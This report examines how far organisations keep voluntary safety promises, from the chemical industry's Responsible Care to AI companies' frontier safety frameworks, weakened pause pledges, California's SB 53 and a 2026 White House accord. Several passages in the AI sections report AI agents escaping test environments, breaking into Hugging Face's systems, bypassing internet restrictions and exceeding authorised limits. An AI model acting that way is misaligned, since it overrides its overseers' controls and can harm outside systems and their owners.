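Voluntary company programmes raise the same problem on a larger scale. The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and public trust in the industry had collapsed. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

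The codes specified what companies should do but did not set the results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to keep reducing waste but could choose its own target. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the results to the association, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

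King and Lenox tested the programme against data that companies had to give the US Environmental Protection Agency. They examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

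Members improved no faster than nonmembers. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms or plants. This stricter test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. The results are therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm.

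The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A typical member could therefore have truthfully reported that it was following the codes and that its pollution had dropped sharply, even if the codes had not caused the drop. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

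The study could make members look worse than they were, because they may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies. The programme may also have helped indirectly by drawing attention to nonmembers, which improved faster after it began. And emissions are only one part of safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) lists it among the studies that found self-regulation beneficial.

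The programme seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008) found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies less after the programme began. King took a more favourable view of the programme's environmental record in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, citing newer evidence that members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But a company can gain from a reputation for safety even if its plants are no safer, so a rising share price is poor evidence of adherence.

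### What outside certification added

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". They contrasted Responsible Care with a programme run by US nuclear plant operators, which one researcher considered highly successful. The nuclear regulator could inspect a plant and shut it down, and on at least one occasion it did so after the operators' institute shared its assessment.

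The chemical association made independent certification mandatory from 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Accredited firms inspected company headquarters and plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years.

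Certification did not noticeably improve results. The published version of the study (2019) covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

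One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a management system, not whether its emissions met a fixed limit. A plant could have excellent procedures for setting and reviewing goals and still choose easy goals. Also, by 2002, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so nonmembers had to do much of the same work.

Outside certification can still be worthwhile. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. An organisation that pays for an audit should ask what the auditor will measure, and whether a plant with good paperwork and poor results could pass.

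### Signs of paper compliance

Paper compliance occurs when staff record a step that they skipped or did without effect. Three signs suggest it, but each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every unit reports 98% to 100% | The step is easy, or equipment makes it automatic | Watch a random sample of cases without warning, and count each item |
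| Nobody records an exception | The guidance has very few valid exceptions | Examine cases where exceptions are likely, such as emergencies |
| Outcomes do not change | The step has little effect, or the harm is too rare to measure | Measure the step's immediate result, and compare it with units that have not adopted the guidance |

A near-perfect adherence rate is most suspicious when staff report on themselves, the task has many parts and the score will be published. It is more believable for a single step that produces its own record. In the eight-hospital study, several hospitals used a device to monitor blood oxygen in 99% or 100% of operations, and there is little reason to doubt those figures.

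A small audit is enough to check a high reported rate. If a hospital truly completes 98% of its checklists, the chance of finding three or more incomplete ones in 20 randomly chosen operations is less than 1%. An unobtrusive observer who finds eight incomplete checklists in such a sample has good reason to reject the official figure.

Missing exceptions are easy to overlook because a record without any looks like good news. A typical Ontario hospital performed about 650 procedures in three months, roughly 75 of them emergencies. If its records show no omission or delay in any of those 75, a manager should ask the staff how they handled the most urgent ones. The same question applies to an AI company that reports completing every safety test on schedule.

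Outcomes are the hardest sign to interpret. At Ontario's average death rate, that hospital would expect four or five deaths in three months, so even if deaths fell by half, it could easily be luck. The hospital would learn more from a result that is far more common and more directly tied to a checklist step, such as whether patients received antibiotics within an hour before the incision. The anaesthetic record can show this independently of the checklist.

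If observers find that staff skip the step, the organisation has an adherence problem and should look for the cause. If staff perform the step properly but its immediate result does not improve, the step may be badly designed. If the immediate result improves but harm does not fall over many cases, the guidance may address the wrong danger, and pressing staff for a higher adherence score will not help.

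## How far AI companies have kept to their safety frameworks

By the end of 2024, 16 AI companies had published evidence that they were keeping about half of the promises they made to the White House. That figure is the closest thing to an adherence rate, but it depends as much on what the companies disclosed as on what they did. Several leading developers have since weakened or withdrawn promises to pause if their models become too dangerous. OpenAI did stop some training in 2026, mostly after its AI agents had got past their controls. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and a watchdog has accused OpenAI of failing to do so.

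### Strength, conduct, proof and revision

Suppose four companies each publish a safety framework. The first promises very little and does all of it. The other three promise outside testing of every model. The second skips the tests, the third does them but publishes no evidence, and the fourth deletes the promise a month before its first test is due. Only the second company broke its promise, but an outsider could not tell it from the third, and the fourth would have a perfect record because it deleted its promise in time.

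Anyone judging a company needs to know how strong its framework is, whether the company did what it promised, whether it can show that it did, and whether it changed the framework before the promise came due. Most published assessments measure how strong the frameworks are or how much evidence companies disclose, and there is little direct evidence of what companies have done.

Promises to publish something are the easiest to check. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 companies that did so and six that did not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. It also describes a clear breach by xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

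### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. These commitments are nonbinding and cover some of the same topics as frontier safety frameworks, but they are not frameworks themselves because the companies did not each write their own.

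*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the wording required, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and counted only what they could find by 31 December 2024.

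Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. This is modest agreement for yes-or-no scores, since random scoring would produce agreement on about half. One main cause of the disagreements was vague wording. For example, the companies had promised to "protect children", but nobody had defined what would count as doing so.

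The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17%. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment. The paper gives the average as 22.9% in one place, but only 17% matches its scores for individual companies.

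A score of zero can mean that a company broke its promise, that it kept the promise but published nothing about it, or that the researchers missed what it published. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues still thought it fair to give a zero when they found no disclosure, because the companies had made their promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency. The rule also lets companies raise their scores by disclosing more.

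Scoring companies zero on anything they said nothing about probably makes them look worse than they were. Medical records have the same weakness. If the companies had done the work behind half of their zeros, the average would be 77% instead of 53%. The error is likely to be largest for security, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief.

Other scoring choices made the companies look better. Companies that produce no audio or images received full marks for watermarking them, which helped make watermarking the highest-scoring commitment, at 92%. Removing those companies would lower the overall average to about 50%, by a rough calculation. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although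 encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

The commitments that companies kept most visibly also tended to serve their interests. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared nonpublic information with the government, through agreements that gave a US government institute access to their models.

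The study cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did. The companies that signed first scored higher than those that signed two months later, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments. The same problem arises with Virginia's sentencing guidelines. The evidence also predates most of the frontier safety frameworks now in force. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

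### How strong the frameworks are

Stelling and her colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54%.

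These percentages measure a company's written framework, not its behaviour. A detailed document would score better than a short one, however careful or careless the company's staff were. The researchers also gave lower scores for wording such as "may consider". They deliberately set an ambitious standard, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean it neglected two thirds of its duties.

The scores show how hard it would be to catch a company breaking its framework. No company stated how likely a disaster would have to be before it counted as unacceptable. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for numerical danger thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning significant help to someone who wants to cause harm. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI development is a rare exception. It is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024,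 sustained for several months, which someone with access to the company's data could check.

The pause commitments were also weak. No company scored above 50% for having a clear policy of stopping work when safeguards fall short. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. Meta's commitment applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply if a competitor had an equally dangerous model.

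The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies for its more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026). The evidence, collected up to 3 June 2026, covered the companies' conduct as well as their documents and included survey replies from the five that responded. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Strength of framework, SaferAI | Framework grade, June 2026 | Overall grade, June 2026 |
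|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F | F |

The columns use different standards, so OpenAI's 83% and 33% do not contradict each other. The 83% reflects public evidence that the company kept some loosely worded promises, and the 33% comes from comparing its framework with the practices expected of a nuclear plant or an airline.

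Both sets of framework ratings are expert judgements by critics of the industry. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which measures agreement with a policy rather than safe conduct. Panel members chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. SaferAI discloses that it helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third in its ranking.

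The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, so the two ratings are not independent, and their agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI lead is weaker confirmation than it appears. SaferAI's ratings are easier to check than the institute's because SaferAI publishes a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so even a reader who thinks its standard is unreasonable can see which clauses are vague.

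### Promises changed before they fell due

SaferAI's score for Anthropic is based on a version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that is no longer in force. The policy used to include a promise to pause the training of more capable models if Anthropic could not make them safe enough. In the third version, published in February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

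Even under the previous version of its framework, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that its own model would then add little to the danger. Anthropic did explain the 2026 change at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with revisions for which other companies gave no clear reason.

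The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. According to its reviewers, OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, and Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The reviewers give less detail about Meta's changes.

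Google DeepMind's revisions to its framework made some commitments vaguer, which makes it harder to tell whether the company has broken them. Version 2.0 included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave the example of doubling the rate of progress seen between 2020 and 2024. Version 3.0 replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also replaced the names of the three councils responsible for oversight with a reference to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer ask whether a particular council met.

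xAI's case is more troubling. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final framework without them. The company may have had good reasons for the change, and it had never formally adopted the draft. But anyone who compared Grok 4 only with the final framework would find no breach.

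The companies defend these changes by arguing that a pause by one developer achieves little if the others carry on. They say the careful company would lose customers, staff and influence, and the dangerous capability would reach the market anyway. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warned in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage against less careful competitors. The argument is strongest when a competitor is close behind and has weaker safeguards.

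Critics reply that if every company measures its duties against its competitors, standards can fall without anyone breaking a rule. For example, if each new model may pose up to 10% more risk than the riskiest one already available, five releases could raise the accepted risk by 61%. One of the institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

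The critics have the stronger argument on adherence. The main value of a pause commitment was that it would hold under competitive pressure, even though competitors' behaviour may be a good reason for a company not to pause. If the commitment applies only when competition is weak, it may never require a pause. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But the institute notes that these statements depended on many companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms, and did not specify what would trigger a pause.

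Revising a framework can be reasonable, just as doctors' guidelines change when the evidence does. But an assessor should keep the old text and count withdrawn promises separately. If a company makes ten promises, keeps seven, breaks one and deletes two before they fall due, it has kept 88% of the eight that remain but 70% of the original ten.

### Decisions to pause or hold back

Giving up money or time for safety is better evidence of a company's commitment than publishing a report. OpenAI made such sacrifices several times in 2026, after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

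On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

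In September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they could use tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

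Of OpenAI's pauses, the one decided on 7 August follows most closely from its written framework. Cyber capability is one of the risks OpenAI measures under the framework, and the company had promised to "halt further development" at the critical level. The other pauses responded mainly to agents getting out of control. The framework lists some related dangers, such as an AI that undermines its safeguards, but the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, says it includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may therefore have gone further than the framework required.

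The release of Astra is harder to judge. OpenAI formally rated the model critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. The promised halt presumably lasts only until the company considers its safeguards adequate. But when Stelling and colleagues assessed the framework, it described in detail the security needed for models one level below critical and gave no comparable detail for critical models. Outsiders therefore had no published standard for judging whether the release kept the promise.

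These cases show that a leading developer will sometimes stop work even when that means a real sacrifice. They are weaker evidence that it will stop because a test result exceeds a threshold, before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI was also under heavy public scrutiny after July, and California's attorney general announced a formal investigation in September. Most of what outsiders know about the pauses comes from OpenAI.

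The institute reports that Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract after keeping to one of its stated limits. The company had refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That refusal concerned how a customer could use the model, and did not test the company's promise to pause.

### Who can overrule the safety staff

In the leading US companies, executives make the decisions with advice from safety staff. The table shows the decision-making arrangements in the frameworks that SaferAI assessed, with some later details from the institute. The entry for Anthropic describes its framework before the 2026 revision.

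| Company | Who reviews the risk | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders, who can act without the group, though a board committee can reverse them |
| Anthropic | Internal teams and sometimes outside experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who report decisions to the board and a separate trust |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed governance body | Unclear whether anyone can stop a release independently of the executives |
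| Meta | Outside experts, where the company considers them relevant | A leadership team; the framework gives the board no power over releases |
| Naver | A risk management working group | The board or its risk management committee |
| xAI | No advisory body specified | Not defined |

Someone has to make the final decision, and safety staff can be wrong too, but the executives who interpret the clause calling for a pause would lose revenue from one. A board committee that can reverse their decisions offers some protection if it learns of the disagreement in time. The institute recommends going further and removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to override the advisory group.

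Few of the frameworks provide for independent checks. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. G42 promised annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", a gap similar to the one in the chemical industry's certification scheme. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

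Employees who see a breach may be the only people able to report it. By June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies in the institute's index, had published a whistleblowing policy. In the version of its framework that SaferAI assessed, Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. A framework that staff can enforce only by going to the press is weak, but without staff disclosures outsiders would learn very little about decisions that companies keep private.

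### California's law and the case against OpenAI

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they can still choose most of what they commit to. Elsewhere, most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

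Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that in September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law at least three times that year. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document the law requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. It would then assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, with particular safeguards required at each tier.

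OpenAI published no such tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, though it did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It described the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations.

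The tiers' absence is easy to verify but does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law. The company may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, in which case the outcome would depend on whether it had promised to publish them. If it never assigned them, it would have to argue that the older assessments served the same purpose. That would be hard to argue for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess.

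The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. By comparison, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California's AI industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Being found to have broken its own safety rules would probably hurt OpenAI more than the fine.

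The law could also encourage companies to promise less, because vague clauses are harder to violate. The evidence so far is mixed. The institute found that five leading companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and Europe approached, but it criticised them for lacking numerical thresholds and independent audits.

Meanwhile, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating the Hugging Face attack. His office said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with state law. On 16 November he sued OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. As far as the press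 accounts show, neither claim depends on the missing risk tiers.

The unfair competition claim is still relevant to voluntary frameworks because the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing. If a court accepts that argument, a company could be liable for a safety promise that no law required it to make. Clinical guidelines can acquire some legal force in a similar way.

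IBTimes UK also reports the state's claim that OpenAI disclosed more than 80 losses of control over its agents during testing. The figure covers incidents the company reported, not confirmed attacks. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

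In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Public Citizen and three other nonprofits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of violating the same competition law, and ask for a court order against them. No court had ruled on whether OpenAI had violated California law when the attorney general filed his suit.

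## Estimating adherence to a voluntary AI safety framework

Six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026. Evidence from comparable frameworks suggests that they will complete about 80% of its formal steps, such as hiring an auditor, on time, but that only about 40% of its duties will work as intended. Both figures are illustrative and depend heavily on judgement. Setting out the reasoning step by step lets readers replace an assumption they disagree with and see how the estimates change.

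### The accord and its four duties

President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describe what each company should do:

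1. Run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack into other systems.
2. "Empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
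4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work, receive the auditors' reports and make sure that the company fixes problems.

None of these duties is a pause commitment, and the wording is weak. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" take these steps, and the word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standard for the auditors.

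The duties became more definite on 3 December, when US officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of the agreement. By 31 December, each company was to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it would introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

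All these dates were still in the future when the White House published its statement, so there was no adherence to measure. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start work with little to audit against.

### Questions to ask about each duty

A company is more likely to fulfil a duty if the wording is specific, outsiders can observe the result, it costs little to carry out, and someone independent checks compliance. The accord's duties vary a good deal on these points.

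| Duty | Specific? | Observable? | Costly to keep? | Checked by an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | No: "robust" has no definition | Very little, unless a failure becomes public | Yes, if a control delays a release | Only through the auditor |
| Internal team | Partly: a team is easy to identify, but "empower" is vague | Its existence is, but its authority is not | Cheap to create, costly to obey | Only through the auditor |
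| External auditor | Partly: someone must do the work, but nobody has defined the tests | Yes, if the company names the auditor and publishes the report | Moderately: the auditor needs access and may find faults | The auditor is an outsider, but nobody checks the auditor |
| Board committee | Mostly | Only if the company reports its meetings | Cheap to hold a meeting | No |

Whether a company has kept its duty to run internal controls can depend on how the duty is interpreted. Under a literal reading, the company must ensure that its models do not hack into other systems, so a single intrusion would be a breach. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. At most three of the six companies would therefore have kept this duty if it had applied earlier in 2026. If "robust" only means that a company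 has made a serious effort to prevent intrusions, all six could claim to comply. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the accord, asks which agency or document would settle the question.

A company can truthfully report that it has an internal team even if the team has little power. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company ignored them. A better test of the team's power is whether executives have ever delayed a release because of its objections.

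The external auditor is the most promising of the four, but each company can choose its own. The Cato Institute considers this an advantage because it avoids a slow government licensing system. This freedom also lets a company choose an auditor who is unlikely to cause trouble. Keeping this promise may be weak evidence of the accord's influence, since Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Anthropic, OpenAI and other signatories had already committed to independent evaluators.

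### From a starting rate to a range

The estimate takes five steps.

A case is one duty at one company, so six companies with four duties each make 24 cases. Each case needs two yes-or-no questions. Did the company complete the formal step by 31 January 2027? Would an independent assessor with full access agree that the duty achieved its purpose during the first year? The gap between the two answers measures paper compliance.

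**2. Starting rate.** The closest precedent is the set of promises companies made to the White House from 2023, on which 16 companies averaged 53%. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged 77%, while the ten companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, including Nvidia, averaged 41%. Using 41% for both Nvidia and xAI gives the six signatories an average of 65%. This may be too high for xAI, which did not sign the earlier promises. As a rough check, 12 of the 18 companies (67%) that Stelling and colleagues listed had published the frameworks promised in Seoul.

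The third step is to adjust the estimate for each duty. The table adds or subtracts 10 percentage points for each strong reason to expect better or worse adherence. The size of this adjustment is a judgement. In one study, Dutch doctors followed clear recommendations 31 percentage points more often than vague ones. The study could not show that the wording caused the difference, so about a third of the gap seems a cautious allowance.

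| Duty | Formal step on time | Estimate | Duty works as intended | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | +10 has a date, +10 cheap | 85% | −10 vague, −10 hard to observe, −10 costly if it delays a release | 35% |
| Internal team | +10 has a date, +10 cheap | 85% | −10 vague, −10 hard to observe, −10 costly if executives must obey it | 35% |
| External auditor | +10 has a date | 75% | −10 no technical standard, −10 company chooses the auditor | 45% |
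| Board committee | +10 has a date, +10 cheap, −10 "will aim" | 75% | −10 hard to observe, −10 relies on what managers report | 45% |
| Average | | 80% | | 40% |

**4. Range.** A simple way to get a range is to recalculate the averages with no adjustments, then with adjustments twice as large. The average then runs from 65% to 95% for formal steps and from 15% to 65% for working duties. These ranges are not confidence intervals, because nobody has measured how often such adjustments turn out to be right.

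The estimate for working duties could be too low. The earlier promises were vague too, so the starting rate already reflects some of the vagueness that the table deducts for again. The scoring of those promises also counted undisclosed work as failure. But it was lenient in other ways, and an assessor with full access would be stricter. It is unclear which error is larger.

**5. Check the result.** The estimate for formal steps implies that the companies will complete about 19 of the 24 by the end of January 2027. If they complete fewer than 16, the upward adjustments were a mistake. The count should separate steps for which there is no evidence from steps that were not done, because the companies have not promised to publish everything they do. The estimate for working duties is much harder to check, and outsiders may never have the access they need to check it.

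### What the average hides

Suppose that safety depends on five duties: the accord's four and a promise to delay a release until safeguards are ready. If a company keeps each duty 80% of the time, its average adherence is 80% whether or not the failures coincide. But all five duties hold in 33% of cases (0.8 to the fifth power) if the failures are independent, and in 80% if they always coincide.

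Based on the estimates in the table, a company would complete all four of the accord's formal steps 41% of the time if failures are independent, and 75% of the time if they coincide as much as possible. Failures within a company probably tend to coincide, because the same executives fund the internal team, choose the auditor and decide what the board hears.

Coinciding failures help in this calculation, but they are dangerous when duties back each other up. If any one of five duties could prevent an accident, the company would have no protection in 1 case in 3,125 if failures were independent, but in 1 case in 5 if they coincided. The accord contains some duties that back each other up and some that depend on each other. An auditor can catch a fault that the internal team missed, but neither can help if the company does nothing about it.

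An average across companies can also obscure the company that matters most. If five signatories keep all four duties and the sixth keeps none, the average is 83%. The average excludes companies that did not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the earlier promises. The Cato Institute also asks what would happen if a new developer declined to follow the standard.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

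Vague wording, unnoticed departures and the weak effect of urging people to comply are problems in medicine that probably carry over to AI companies. Calling an accord "morally binding" is closer to urging than to the best-tested measures for doctors, and even those typically raise adherence by only 3 to 7 points. The phrase therefore does not justify an upward adjustment in the table.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A doctor who dislikes a guideline cannot rewrite it, but an AI company can revise its own framework and may help to write a shared one. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing one unnamed source, that Meta's chief executive began thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before. As with Virginia's sentencing guidelines, high adherence to rules that companies write or help to write would be weak evidence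 that the rules changed anything.

An AI company that delays a release to follow a safety framework may lose customers to a rival, a pressure most doctors do not face because patients rarely leave them for a colleague who skips a guideline to save time. The Homeland Security Newswire article argues that nothing in the accord changes the commercial incentive to keep testing more capable models.

AI companies also face few decisions that matter for measuring adherence, so a good record is hard to interpret. A company that keeps a promise 80% of the time has a 51% chance of keeping it at three releases in a row. Even one that keeps it half the time has a 13% chance. Ruling out a true rate of 80% or less at the usual 5% level would take 14 releases without a failure. At three releases a year, that is almost five years, by which time the framework would probably have changed.

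Doctors work under a licensing body that does not enforce every guideline but can end their careers for serious misconduct. AI companies have no equivalent. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the arrangement, but without powers it would not be a licensing body. The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish companies that break public promises. Duball observes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. California's SB 53 already gives some promises legal force.

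Most of the medical measures also work on an individual's memory, habits or reputation. A monthly email about antibiotics may change what one doctor prescribes, but there is no comparable evidence that a similar reminder would change a company decision involving engineers, lawyers, executives and a board. In a group that size, it can be unclear who is responsible, but there are also more people who might object.

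These differences support the pessimistic view that the 60% adherence typical of medicine is too high an estimate for any promise that is expensive for an AI company to keep. AI companies can rewrite the rules, lose money by following them and keep most of the evidence private. Chemical companies were in a similar position, and those that joined their industry's voluntary programme cut pollution no faster than those that did not.

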